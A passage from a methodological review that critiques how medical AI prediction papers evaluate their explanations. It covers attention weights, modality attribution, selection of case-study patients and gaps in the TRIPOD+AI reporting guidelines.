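Lovelace and colleagues observe that research on attention usually examines only individual predictions. Their model can also be interpreted across patients because its last step is a weighted sum of problem scores, with the same weights for every patient. They trained it five times on different parts of the data from 45,260 intensive care stays and reported each problem's average weight and how much it varied.

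| Problem, for death within 30 days | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid, electrolyte and acid-base disorders | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| Puncture of vessel | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| Pneumonia | 0.078 | 0.026 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.072 | 0.040 |
| Heart failure without hypertension | 0.067 | 0.016 |

A summary like this can reveal instability that a single patient's example cannot. In the model for readmission within 30 days, anaemia had an average weight of 0.069 with a standard deviation of 0.061, so its importance depended heavily on the training run. But the table, which ranks "puncture of vessel" second, doesn't show that the model might be inferring punctures from blankets and skin cream. Only the individual patient's example showed that.

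*Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer* (Paolo, Greco and colleagues, 2025) predicts survival from the medical reports of 231 Italian patients. Its model finds medical terms in each sentence, weighs the terms, and then weighs the sentences. The paper reports average attention weights as well as an example patient, who had an estimated 86% risk of dying within 29 months. Sentences about a leaking heart valve, a heart attack and certain drugs had the largest weights for this patient, 0.081 and 0.069. Whether 0.081 is large depends on how many sentences share the total weight, since it would be about average among 12 sentences but about eight times the average among 100.

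Paolo and colleagues then averaged the attention weights for each type of term over all its occurrences. Other illnesses and the tumour's tissue type ranked high, and so did the patient's height and body weight, which had also stood out in the example. This confirms that the high attention to height and body weight in the example was not a fluke, but it doesn't show that they affected the predictions. The terms in a sentence share its attention, so a term in a short sentence tends to get a large attention weight. Height and body weight may tend to appear in short sentences. A removal test on all the reports would show whether they affected the predictions.

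The researchers also retrained the model on shuffled survival times and compared its attention with the original's. The average cosine similarity was 0.578, which they consider a relatively substantial difference. That is hard to judge without knowing how similar the attention of two properly trained models would be. They then asked four experts how far they agreed with the highlighted sentences for four patients, and report an overall agreement of 67.2%. This appears to be 43 of a possible 64 points, with each answer scored from 0 to 4, since 43/64 is 67.2%. On that scale, answering "neutral" every time would give 50%. Even unanimous approval for all four patients would have been compatible with a success rate of 40%.

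*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) summarises one level of its explanations well but only illustrates the other. One network estimates the risk of death in hospital from 48 hours of vital signs, and another estimates it from the notes. A logistic regression combines the two estimates, so each source's share of a prediction is easy to calculate. Across 2,448 test stays, the median share of the notes was about 37%, and in roughly half the stays it was between 25% and 45%.

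The researchers also counted how often the two networks agreed on whether the risk was above 50%. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

| Vital signs and notes | Share of stays | Death rate | Deaths, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low risk | 78.8% | 3.8% | 73 |
| In conflict | 16.1% | 27.9% | 110 |
| Both high risk | 5.1% | 66.9% | 84 |

The most tempting patient for a case study is one who died after both networks predicted a high risk. Only about 84 of the 2,448 stays were like this. More deaths than that occurred in stays where the networks' predictions differed, and another 73 occurred in stays where both predicted a low risk. A case study of the tempting patient alone would therefore give a misleading picture of how the system usually works.

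Bakumenko and colleagues use Integrated Gradients instead of attention to assess individual measurements and words. They give examples of the results, such as the phrase "poor prognosis" raising the estimated risk, but do not report how often each feature mattered across the test set. They also do not report a random sample of explained patients or a review by clinicians. The paper therefore supports general statements about how the model weighs vital signs against notes, but not about which words or measurements it relies on.

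For each common feature, a fuller summary would state how many patients had it highlighted, how much their estimates changed when the researchers removed it, and how many estimates rose or fell. It would give the same figures for random features. A case study could then show where its patient falls in that distribution, so readers can see whether the example is typical.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

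*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the main guideline for papers on medical prediction models, does not require any of this. Under its 27-item checklist, authors should justify the size of their study, give enough detail for others to run the model, report its performance with confidence intervals and for key subgroups, and discuss limitations. No item in the main checklist covers explanations or the choice of example patients. A paper could therefore satisfy all 27 items even if its only evidence that the model is interpretable is one hand-picked patient record.

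Collins and colleagues describe the items as minimum requirements, so authors are free to report more. Several items would apply to explanations with little change. Authors who have to justify how many patients they used to measure the AUROC could also justify how many they used to judge the highlights, and give confidence intervals for both results.

Reviews from 2026 describe the same gap. *Ten key considerations* for interpretable models notes that TRIPOD+AI and its companion risk-of-bias tool, PROBAST+AI, focus on other matters. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* notes that there are established measures of a model's accuracy but no agreed framework for evaluating explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that only 16 of 169 studies reported an explanation method, and that using one did not establish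 that the explanations were meaningful, stable or useful.

*Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification, treatment response*, a review of colorectal cancer research, recommends that researchers name the intended user and decision in advance, test whether explanations are faithful and stable, and report whether they are consistent across patient groups. It also warns against treating a plausible attention map as causal evidence, the mistake made in the inference about RETAIN's two drugs.

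*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* recommends explaining both individual predictions and the model as a whole, and repeating the SHAP calculation on, for example, 1,000 random resamples of the data. A model fails if its most influential features keep changing rank or direction. Developers should also reconsider a model if implausible features dominate its explanations without good reason. However, developers could respond to that last rule by adjusting the explanation method until the implausible features disappear, as He and colleagues did when they constrained their insulin model's explanations to satisfy three experts. The model would still use those features, but no example patient's explanation would show them.
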